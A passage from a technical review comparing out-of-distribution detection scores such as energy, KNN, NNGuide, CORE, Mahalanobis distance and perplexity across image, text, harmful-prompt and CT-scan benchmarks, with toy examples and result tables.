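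The toy model with logits (*x*, −*x*) shows one way ViM can fail. If the training features scatter around (5, 0) and (−5, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the average residual is about 0.8 and α is about 6.3. The input (5, 6) scores about −33 and is easy to reject. But the average training example scores about 0, while (0.5, 0), near the decision boundary, scores 0.8. ViM accepts this second input because α matches the averages of the two components but not their spreads, so ordinary variation in the residual outweighs the low energy. The problem should usually be smaller in a real network, which discards many directions whose fluctuations partly cancel.

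### NNGuide: energy weighted by the neighbours

*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) combines the energy score with a form of KNN. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the method is meant to reject both a fox, which may lie in the small gap between the two classes, and inputs far from both classes.

Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the energy score by a guidance term *G*:

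$$\mathrm{NNGuide}(x) = \mathrm{Energy}(x)\cdot G(x), \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Energy}(x_{(i)})\,\cos\bigl(\phi(x_{(i)}), \phi(x)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. NNGuide multiplies each stored image's cosine by that image's energy score and averages the *k* largest products. A stored image that the network classified with low confidence therefore has little effect on the average. Park and colleagues use *k* = 10 and store 1% of the training images.

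In the toy model, with stored points at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and *k* = 1, a typical training point scores 5 × 5 = 25. The input (5, 6) has the same energy but a cosine of 0.64, and scores 16. The input (0.5, 0) has a cosine of 1 but an energy of 0.81, and scores 4. Both unusual inputs now rank below the typical one, which neither energy nor KNN distance achieved alone.

NNGuide also outperformed both of its components on the four ImageNet networks that Park and colleagues tested. The table gives the mean FPR95 (%) over five OOD datasets.

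| Network | Energy | KNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| MobileNet | 88.7 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.4 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| RegNet | 24.7 | 31.3 | 16.5 |

Only part of the gain comes from combining two scores. On the ResNet-50, multiplying energy by the KNN score gave an FPR95 of 33.5%, and adding them gave 34.0%. The guidance term alone, which weights the neighbours by confidence but leaves out the new input's energy, gave 30.3%. The weighting therefore accounts for much of the improvement over ordinary KNN. It is still a kind of combination, because the weights come from the logits of the stored examples.

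NNGuide depends on a good energy score. Park and colleagues found that its performance closely followed that of the logit score they put into it, and on a CIFAR-100 network it lowered energy's FPR95 by less than two points. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) identifies another weakness. Energy grows with the length of the new feature vector, but *G* does not depend on that length. In the toy model, doubling (5, 6) to (10, 12) doubles the NNGuide score from 16 to 32, so the input looks more familiar than a typical training point.

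### CORE: confidence and the direction of the remainder

CORE, the method of Yang, Kim and Bahk, starts from the predicted class. Let *w* be that class's row in the weight matrix. If the bias is zero, the class's logit is the product *w* · φ(*x*), which depends only on how far the features extend along *w*. To separate this part from the rest, one looks for the multiple *aw* that leaves a remainder at right angles to *w*:

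$$w\cdot\bigl(\phi(x) - a\,w\bigr) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{w\cdot\phi(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The features are then the sum of a part along *w* and a remainder ρ(*x*):

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w\cdot\phi(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w + \rho(x)$$

Changing the remainder leaves the predicted class's logit unchanged but can change the other logits, so Yang, Kim and Bahk overstate when they describe it as everything the classifier ignores. Suppose two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input has the features (5, 3). The classifier predicts the first class, so the remainder is (0, 3), which determines the second logit. Only the part of the features that the whole weight matrix multiplies to zero has no effect on any logit.

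Yang, Kim and Bahk found that the remainders of training images from the same class tend to point in a common direction. CORE stores that average direction, *m*, for each class, which on ImageNet takes only about 13 images per class. For a new input, it computes the cosine between the remainder and the stored direction of the predicted class. It then standardises the cosine and the energy score, subtracting the mean for training data and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds them:

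$$\mathrm{CORE}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Energy}(x)-\mu_E}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\cos(\rho(x), m)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Unlike ViM, CORE uses the direction of the leftover features but not their length. In the toy model, (5, 6) and (5, 0.6) have the same logits, and their remainders both point straight up. CORE therefore can't separate them, although the second is an ordinary input and ViM easily rejects the first. Directions carry more information in a network with hundreds of features, but CORE would still miss a remainder of unusual length in the usual direction.

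Yang, Kim and Bahk ran the two components separately on their five networks to measure what each contributes. The figures are mean AUROC over eight OOD datasets, in per cent.

| Network | Energy alone | Remainder alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
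| Swin, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

The combination beats the better component on every network, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. This makes CORE a better default than energy, but not a steadier one in every sense. Its averages vary by 10 points between networks and energy's by 7, though CORE's lowest average is still higher than energy's average on three of the five networks. Energy also has the better worst case across all 40 pairs of ID and OOD data. Both scores do worst with the ResNet-50 on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD dataset, where energy's AUROC is 70.3% and CORE's is 67.6%.

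### Do the components really fail on different inputs?

Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that CORE works because the two parts of the features are orthogonal, which they expect to make the failures of its two components approximately independent. Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee independent failures, because energy uses all the logits, some of which depend on the remainder, and the same unusual input can affect both parts of the features.

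They measured a correlation between CORE's two components of 0.30 with the ResNet-18 and SVHN, and 0.40 with the ResNet-50 and ImageNet-O. For NNGuide's energy and neighbour components, the correlation was 0.75 in the ResNet-18 setting. They conclude that the neighbour component mostly duplicates the information in the energy component. The detection results in that setting are consistent with this, since NNGuide's AUROC of 84.8% lies between energy's 83.5% and KNN's 85.8%, while CORE reaches 89.5%.

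But these correlations seem to pool ID and OOD images. Any two scores that both separate ID from OOD will correlate in such a pool, even if they fail on entirely different images. Correlations within each group are a better guide, and for CORE on the ResNet-18 they are only 0.08 among ID images and average 0.07 among OOD images. Yang, Kim and Bahk don't report within-group correlations for NNGuide, so the contrast between 0.75 and 0.30 may exaggerate the difference between the methods.

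Low correlation also doesn't predict the gain well. CORE's components are most correlated on the WideResNet, at 0.49 among ID images and 0.30 among OOD images, yet combining them helps most there. For a rough comparison, two independent, normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 81% each would reach about 89% when added with equal weight. CORE averages 84.9%, which is about half of that improvement. The components differ enough to be worth combining, but they still share many mistakes.

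Adding the scores can miss an input that is abnormal on only one component, because a very high energy can make up for an unusual remainder. For example, an input two standard deviations above average on one component and two below on the other gets a total of zero, like an average training image. Yang, Kim and Bahk say that adding flags an input if either component is abnormal, but taking the lower of the two scores would come closer to that description. They tried a smooth version of this, which had a mean AUROC of 83.8%, about a point lower than adding.

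### Why Li and colleagues think both scores measure the wrong thing

An OOD detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues point out that MSP and energy instead measure uncertainty about the label, while distances measure how unusual the features are. These quantities are often correlated, but training a classifier only on known classes does not ensure that they will be.

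Because of the mismatch, logit scores can both flag in-distribution inputs and miss out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the model rightly gives no single label high confidence, even though the photographs are in-distribution. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. In a separate test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, in the same range as for real trucks.

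They found similar failures in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was correct on 96.3% of its ID test data. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 of four logit scores was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than random guessing. On pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text, it was between 82.6% and 88.4%. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so BART may still classify them correctly, but the result shows that logit scores can completely fail to detect a change of source.

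Li and colleagues tested a distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, on a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, with dogs as the out-of-distribution class. The network classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but the distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% on the dogs. The network didn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely in a two-dimensional plot. Such a plot can't show whether they also overlap in other dimensions, but the result makes it plausible that the network had lost much of the difference.

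### Information the features contain but a distance can't find

Li and colleagues estimated how well a network's features could separate ID from OOD inputs at best by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features. They tested it on held-out features from the same two datasets. No real detector has this advantage, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based method. With DINOv2, a very large image model trained on internet data, this error was still more than 5% on a dataset of new classes chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet.

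Nonlinear methods can outperform the oracle, though, because it is linear. Suppose the ID features form two equal-sized clusters at −5 and 5 on a line, and all the OOD features lie near 0. A linear score can only rank points by their order along the line, so its AUROC is 50%, while the distance to the nearest training point separates ID from OOD perfectly. Li and colleagues call the oracle a "proxy" for the best possible method.

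Even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a detector has to use the right directions to find it. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of the ID and OOD features together and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. The selection used the same OOD data as the test, so the gain shows how much a perfect choice could help, and an operator could not expect to match it.

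The best directions also depended on the OOD data. On one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with new ImageNet-like classes made the Mahalanobis distance clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector to one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore weaken it against another.

A more accurate model of the training data doesn't solve this. Suppose ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact ID density rejects inputs far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. If we also know that OOD inputs lie to the right, we can reject only high values, which raises the AUROC to 92.1%. No amount of ID data can provide that information about OOD inputs.

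### Which arguments carry over to KNN

In their distance experiments, Li and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, not KNN. But KNN, like any other score computed from features, must also fail if ID and OOD inputs have the same features. The example with two densities also applies to KNN, because KNN distance ranks inputs by estimated ID density. Sun and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense region.

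The specific numbers don't carry over to KNN, which might have done better or worse than 53.7% on the dogs and might gain more or less than 10 points from choosing directions. Part of the Mahalanobis distance's error comes from its covariance matrix. On a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced this matrix with one that treats all directions equally, and detection steadily improved even though the fit to the ID data got worse. KNN doesn't use a covariance matrix and already weights all directions equally, so it avoids this fault.

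Irrelevant feature directions can still hurt KNN, but the training method of Ghosal and colleagues suggests that reducing the effect of these directions doesn't always require OOD data. A better selection than using all features equally seems possible, even if Li and colleagues are right that no selection suits every kind of OOD input.

Balachandran (2026) tests KNN more directly in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. He trained document classifiers with one type of document held out and used that type as OOD data. Across four held-out types, KNN had AUROCs of 84.9% to 92.4%, while a linear oracle trained with OOD examples reached 95.9% to 99.2%. For text, he used RoBERTa and 20 Newsgroups posts. With posts about Mac hardware held out, every detector without access to OOD data scored between 51% and 60%, while the oracle reached 88.2%.

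This supports Li and colleagues on a type of network and a corpus that Baran and colleagues also used. But Balachandran's oracle used 77 numbers that describe how the features change when parts of the network are switched off, rather than the features KNN uses. The gap therefore shows that the network contains evidence KNN misses, but that evidence may not be in the features KNN uses.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, mathematically extend the argument about lost features to KNN. They study networks trained on images from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Information about the domain doesn't help to separate the classes, so training tends to compress the features into the few directions that do. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the example that recognising an image as an X-ray would help with OOD detection, but not with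 diagnosing a disease.

If features have little length outside those few directions, and OOD inputs resemble ID inputs within them, the two sets of KNN scores must lie close together. The theorem of Yang, Kar and colleagues puts this as

$$W_1\bigl(S_{\mathrm{ID}}, S_{\mathrm{OOD}}\bigr) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2$$

Here *W*₁ is the average amount the ID scores must move to match the distribution of the OOD scores. The number ε measures the difference within the class directions, τ² is an upper limit on the average squared length outside them, and *L*ₖ is at most 1. They prove a similar limit for MSP and energy, so the problem affects both kinds of score.

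However, the theorem doesn't prove that KNN fails. If all ID distances were 0.001 and all OOD distances were 0.002, the AUROC would be 100% even though the scores were close. The experiments are more convincing. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained networks to preserve some of the information that DINOv2 extracts from images, beyond what the classes require. Over eight single-domain datasets, this reduced KNN's mean FPR95 on images from other domains by 12.9 points, with no loss of accuracy. The network can therefore recover some of the missing information without being trained on the particular OOD data, but only with the help of a model already trained on many domains.

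### What combined scores can and can't answer

Li and colleagues also tested combinations of the two kinds of score. Adding the standardised MSP and Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on iNaturalist or on new ImageNet-like classes, and ViM wasn't consistently better either. They add that logits are computed from the features. An OOD input with the same features as an ID input therefore has the same logits, and no combination of features and logits can separate the two inputs.

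That last point is correct and applies to CORE, but only where the features coincide. Elsewhere, a combination can use evidence that each component alone would miss, and the results for CORE and NNGuide are better than those Li and colleagues found for their simple sum.

CORE improves on energy more consistently for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data. Its AUROC is lower than energy's on only one of the 27 far-OOD pairs, by 0.3 points, but on five of the 13 near-OOD pairs. Those five include CIFAR-10 as OOD data for both CIFAR-100 networks, and SSB-Hard for two of the three ImageNet networks. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that very similar classes can share the same direction in the remainder. The component that should recognise class members then accepts outsiders too, much as with the cats and dogs.

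How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for judging detectors on ID errors and OOD inputs together, and describes SIRC, a method that combines several scores to filter out unreliable predictions. For that purpose, rejecting an ambiguous ID photograph can be right, so the objection that logit scores don't distinguish uncertainty from unfamiliarity is much weaker. Confident mistakes on new classes remain a problem whether the detector is meant to filter out all unreliable predictions or only OOD inputs.

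Training on examples of OOD data would supply the missing information more directly, but Li and colleagues found that this also has narrow limits. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Such examples can help an operator who knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect. Without that knowledge, a combined score is a reasonable way to detect clearly different inputs, but it gives little protection against new classes that the network never learned to tell from the old ones.

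## Whether the advantage holds for every kind of shift

In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, KNN was far ahead of energy when the source of the texts changed but only slightly ahead when the topic changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, an earlier study of text classifiers, found that estimating a text's probability worked better than using the classifier's confidence under background shift, but worse under semantic shift. If KNN followed the same pattern, its advantage would hold only for background shift, which some systems should ignore. In tests on other tasks, KNN does well against logit-based scores on summaries but fails on many harmful prompts.

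### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora, Huang and He compared two scores. One was MSP, from a RoBERTa-base classifier. For the other they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, on the same training texts. The two networks are about equally large. The GPT-2 score is the typical probability that the model gives to a token:

$$s(x) = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

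This is one divided by the perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A higher score means a more familiar text.

For semantic shift, they trained on some classes of a dataset and used the others as OOD data. They did this with HuffPost news and with DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. For background shift, they used three collections of reviews and three of sentence pairs (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column is the classifier's accuracy on the OOD data minus its accuracy on ID data, in percentage points.

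| Training data → OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes → 36 others | 60.2 | 78.9 | no correct label |
| DBPedia, 4 classes → 10 others | 75.4 | 88.8 | no correct label |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
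| Yelp → IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI → RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE → SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE → MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| MNLI → RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

The evidence on background shift is strong. Perplexity outperforms MSP on eleven of the twelve pairs, with a mean of 87.9% against 67.4%. It also outperforms MSP on all twenty pairs that Arora, Huang and He made from five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where MSP never scores above 59.2%.

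The evidence on semantic shift is thinner because it comes from two pairs. On DBPedia, the result also depends on the measure, since perplexity has a lower AUROC than MSP but wrongly rejects fewer ID texts when both catch 95% of the OOD texts. A controlled experiment by Arora, Huang and He gives some further support. MSP's AUROC rose as they moved more news categories from the training data to the OOD data. When they instead appended longer unrelated passages to film sentences, perplexity's AUROC rose.

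### Why confidence ignores the background

Arora, Huang and He explain the split with Bayes' rule. They assume that the semantic features φₛ and the background features φ_b are independent of each other. The probability of a label is then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore doesn't change when only the background does. The density of the input keeps both terms:

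$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$$

Keeping the background features makes detection worse when only the semantic features change. The simulation by Arora, Huang and He has 40 semantic features and 160 background features, all with a standard deviation of 1. The semantic features average 1 in one class and −1 in the other. If a new class's semantic features averaged 0, the exact density of the 40 semantic features would separate it from the known classes with an AUROC of about 98%. Adding the 160 unchanged background features would lower this to about 85%, because their random variation obscures part of the difference. The ideal classifier's confidence would separate the new class almost perfectly, since the new inputs fall between the two known classes.

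That last result depends on where the new class lies. If its inputs lay beyond one of the known classes, as in the first dataset of Tajwar and colleagues, confidence would fail to detect them and density would do better.

Real classifiers also use some background features. If they ignored the background completely, MSP's AUROC would stay near 50% on the sentiment pairs, but it reaches 82.6% and 85.9% when the OOD texts come from SST-2. On IMDB and Yelp, a larger version of RoBERTa raised MSP's AUROC enough to close the gap with perplexity. Arora, Huang and He suspect that the larger model learns some of the background features.

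### Why perplexity is not a KNN distance

KNN distance also estimates a density, but in the classifier's feature space. Perplexity comes from a separate network that has to predict every word, including those that don't help with the label. The classifier can discard information about those words, so KNN distance detects background shift only to the extent that the classifier's features keep some information about the background.

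The two scores also do badly on different data. With IMDB as training data and Yelp as OOD data, perplexity reaches 77.9%, while KNN reached 97.5% in the benchmark by Baran and colleagues. With SST-2 as training data and IMDB as OOD data, perplexity reaches 97.9% and KNN 87.2%. The two studies used different classifiers and test samples, but gaps of 20 and 11 points in opposite directions are too large for those differences alone to explain.

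Perplexity is also unreliable on repetitive text, because language models give repeated phrases a high probability. Arora, Huang and He tested an MNLI model on sentence pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, and perplexity's AUROC fell to 19.6%. On pairs whose sentences differ by a single antonym, and so repeat nearly every word, it fell to 4.5%. Nothing in the KNN calculation favours repetition.

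Arora, Huang and He did not test KNN, so their results don't show that it performs worse than confidence scores under semantic shift. KNN did slightly better than confidence scores in Baran and colleagues' newsgroup tests. The reason for MSP's weakness under background shift still applies, and it probably explains much of KNN's lead there.

### Whether background shift should raise an alarm

A high AUROC looks less desirable given the accuracy figures in the table. A sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 correctly labels 93.8% of SST-2 test sentences and 94.4% of Yelp reviews. Perplexity can flag 95% of those Yelp reviews while flagging only 5.2% of the SST-2 sentences. In a system that sends flagged texts to people, they would have to check reviews that the classifier labels as accurately as its usual texts.

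MSP does badly on this pair because the classifier is confident about the Yelp reviews and usually right. Across the twelve background pairs, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the detector's AUROC is 0.75 for MSP and 0.29 for perplexity. Twelve pairs built from six datasets are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that confidence tracks how much a shift reduces accuracy, while perplexity mostly tracks how different the texts are.

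Full-spectrum OOD detection builds this concern into the test. An input from a known class counts as in-distribution even if its style or source has changed, and only inputs from new classes count as OOD. The blurred dog that Zhang and colleagues count as in-distribution is an example. The AUROC then becomes a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{plain}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

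Here *A*_plain measures how well the detector separates ordinary ID inputs from new classes, *A*_shifted does the same for ID inputs with a changed background, and *w* is the share of ordinary inputs among all ID inputs. Suppose half of the ID inputs have a changed background. A detector that reaches 95% on the ordinary inputs but only 50% on the shifted ones, because it can't tell a changed background from a new class, scores 72.5% overall. A detector that ignores the background and reaches 85% on both kinds of input scores 85% overall. The first detector therefore ranks higher on the ordinary test but lower on the full-spectrum test.

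KNN's large lead on sentiment data would count against it under this rule, because the OOD reviews have the same two labels as the training data. Baran and colleagues did not score their detectors this way, so we can't tell from their results how KNN would rank. A fair test would mix reviews from several sources with texts that have no valid label.

Background shift may still be worth flagging, because an operator without labels for the new data can't know beforehand whether the loss of accuracy will be large or zero. The SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE and 12.2 on MNLI. Arora, Huang and He suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain when the shift is mainly in the background, but they prefer abstaining in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does more harm.

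### Summaries and translations

A model that writes text has no fixed set of classes, so both kinds of score need some adjustment. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The out-of-distribution data were news from other publishers (CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom), stories from Reddit, and two sets of conversations (ForumSum and SAMSum). In one typical failure, the model summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

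Ren and colleagues built a feature vector by averaging the model's internal vectors over all tokens of either the article (input embeddings) or the summary (output embeddings). They fitted one Gaussian to the training embeddings and measured the Mahalanobis distance to it. To get the relative Mahalanobis distance, they subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text. The result is low only for texts that fit the training data better than they fit general web text. For MSP and energy, they treated each generated token as a classification and averaged the scores. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the output embeddings and the two logit-based scores.

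| OOD data | KNN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 86.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 46.0 | 34.3 |
| Newsroom | 79.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| Reddit | 94.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 87.7 |
| ForumSum | 92.6 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 89.9 | 71.5 |
| SAMSum | 96.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 |
| Mean | 89.9 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 77.8 | 67.5 |

KNN performs worse than both Mahalanobis distances on every dataset, but it is much more stable than the energy score. Its AUROC varies by 18 points across datasets, while the energy score's varies by 52 and falls below chance on CNN/Daily Mail. The energy score does slightly better than KNN on Reddit and SAMSum, which differ most obviously from news.

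With input embeddings, KNN scores lower than the relative Mahalanobis distance on four of the five datasets. The exception is CNN/Daily Mail, where KNN scores 88.7%, against 82.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 65.1% for the ordinary one. This one result gives KNN a higher mean than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance (89.8% against 87.9%).

These results probably understate how well KNN can perform. Ren and colleagues took *k* = 1,000 from the ImageNet experiments of Sun and colleagues without tuning it, and they acknowledge that another value might suit their data better. They fitted the Gaussian to 10,000 articles. If the reference set contained the same articles, about a tenth of the training data was closer to each input than its 1,000th neighbour.

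Ren and colleagues also studied English-to-French translation but did not report KNN results for it. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) later ran KNN on both tasks in *AP-OOD*. Each cell in the next table gives the mean AUROC followed by the mean FPR95, over four OOD datasets for summaries and eight for translations.

| Task and embeddings | KNN | Mahalanobis | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
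| Summaries, input | 80.4 / 60.6 | 88.4 / 39.7 | – | 98.9 / 4.7 |
| Summaries, output | 88.5 / 39.0 | 86.0 / 41.5 | 63.8 / 63.2 | 96.4 / 16.3 |
| Translations, input | 71.0 / 80.3 | 71.0 / 80.5 | – | 74.8 / 75.3 |
| Translations, output | 74.4 / 81.1 | 71.5 / 84.3 | 72.3 / 77.1 | 77.4 / 70.4 |

Here KNN beats the Mahalanobis distance on output embeddings, so the earlier ranking does not hold for summaries in general. The two studies disagree most on CNN/Daily Mail, where KNN's AUROC on the input embeddings was 88.7% for Ren and colleagues and 54.3% for Hofmann and colleagues, although both used the same kind of model and the same training corpus. A gap that large is reason to place little trust in either ranking.

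Perplexity here is computed from the translation or summarisation model's own probabilities, so it is the counterpart of MSP. In translation it performs about as well as KNN. Each has the higher AUROC on four of the eight datasets, though KNN's worst result is better (59.0% against 45.1%). Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of acceptable answers. Low probabilities suggest a problem in translation because a source sentence has few good translations, whereas an article has many good summaries, so a model may spread its probability widely even on familiar input.

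AP-OOD is a feature-based score that avoids taking a plain average over tokens. Hofmann and colleagues use a small example to show how such averages can hide an unusual text. Suppose every familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so neither Gaussian nor nearest-neighbour distances between them can separate the texts. AP-OOD learns several directions from the training data. For each direction, it computes an average that gives more weight to tokens pointing that way, then compares the result with the same average over the training corpus. With equal weights and enough directions, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Its large gains on summaries suggest that KNN and Mahalanobis lose a good deal of information when token vectors are simply averaged.

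In Ren and colleagues' translation experiments, none of the detectors could flag legal texts, with AUROCs between 35.5% and 51.1%. But the model translated these texts better than its own held-out data, scoring 53.8 against 41.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. An operator who cares about quality would have wanted the detectors to accept them.

### Harmful prompts

*Trust The Typical* applies OOD detection to chatbot safety, with about 40,000 harmless prompts as the ID data and harmful prompts as the OOD data. It compares KNN, energy and the Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, using twelve sets of harmful prompts. FPR95, which Arora, Huang and He call FAR95, is here the share of harmless prompts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent.

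| Harmful prompts | KNN | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity and hate speech* | | | |
| CivilComments | 80.0 / 87.9 | 56.8 / 92.4 | 62.3 / 97.7 |
| Davidson | 77.2 / 94.3 | 50.8 / 96.3 | 62.9 / 97.6 |
| HASOC | 83.1 / 82.4 | 57.7 / 92.5 | 67.0 / 96.2 |
| HatEval | 83.7 / 80.6 | 55.9 / 93.4 | 70.1 / 97.0 |
| OffensEval | 80.3 / 90.0 | 57.7 / 93.6 | 72.6 / 96.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 80.4 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 92.2 | 62.6 / 95.8 |
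| *Jailbreaks and harmful requests* | | | |
| AdvBench | 42.5 / 100.0 | 54.9 / 98.3 | 27.2 / 99.8 |
| BeaverTails | 22.1 / 99.7 | 51.7 / 96.3 | 25.2 / 99.7 |
| HarmBench | 56.0 / 95.5 | 58.1 / 96.0 | 41.5 / 99.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 67.2 / 95.6 | 47.8 / 97.6 | 53.6 / 96.3 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 37.9 / 100.0 | 53.1 / 100.0 | 22.4 / 100.0 |
| XSTest | 45.0 / 100.0 | 45.8 / 98.1 | 22.9 / 100.0 |

KNN leads on all six toxicity sets. On the six sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests, it is near or below chance on all but JailbreakBench. Its false-alarm rate on the toxicity sets, meaning the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 81% to 94%, which would make the detector unusable even where its AUROC is best.

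An AUROC of 22.1% on BeaverTails means that the harmful prompts usually lie closer to the stored harmless prompts than other harmless prompts do, probably because the harmful and stored prompts are both short, plainly worded requests. Insults and hateful posts look different from requests, so a distance can detect them by their style. If so, KNN is responding to a background shift that happens to accompany the harm in insults and hateful posts but not in BeaverTails.

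Energy varies far less than KNN over the twelve sets (13 points against 62), but only because it is close to chance on all of them. The comparison also puts energy at a disadvantage, because harmless prompts have no natural classes. Other logit-based methods used a classifier trained to tell harmless prompts from synthetic text, and its logits have little to do with the content of a request.

The paper's own method, T3, also uses neighbours, but it computes four statistics from them in each of three embedding models. It reaches AUROCs of 92% to 99% on the toxicity sets, but its two versions reach only 58% to 73% on BeaverTails and XSTest. Two of the four statistics depend on which other prompts are in the test batch, so a batch full of harmful prompts gives T3 information that isn't available to a detector that scores one prompt at a time. Removing those two statistics raised T3's false-alarm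 rate in a separate test from about 1% to between 21% and 35%.

### Survival prediction from CT scans

Logit-based scores can also fail because the logits don't mean what the scores assume. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict from a CT scan how long a patient with head and neck cancer will live or stay free of relapse. It uses scans of 2,366 patients, split by four scanner settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and tube current. With four outcomes to predict, this gave 16 models, each tested on 100 scans with the setting it was trained on and 100 with a different one. The medical question stays the same, so these are background shifts.

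The shifts lowered accuracy sharply in some cases and not at all in others. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. A change in exposure time lowered the C-index for relapse in distant parts of the body from 0.89 to 0.59. A change in slice thickness left the C-index for overall survival at 0.66.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the four settings.

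| Outcome | Energy | MSP | HazardDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 41.4 | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| No local relapse | 41.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 |
| No regional relapse | 45.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| No distant relapse | 44.5 | 54.8 | 56.0 |

Energy does worse than chance on every outcome. A large logit in a classifier is evidence for a class, but in these survival models the logits describe risk over a series of time intervals. Most patients have no event early on, so training pushes many of the logits towards negative values. Scans with unfamiliar settings get higher logits, closer to zero, and therefore energy scores that mark them as more familiar. MSP stays near chance, which is expected if the shift mostly raises all the logits by a similar amount, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

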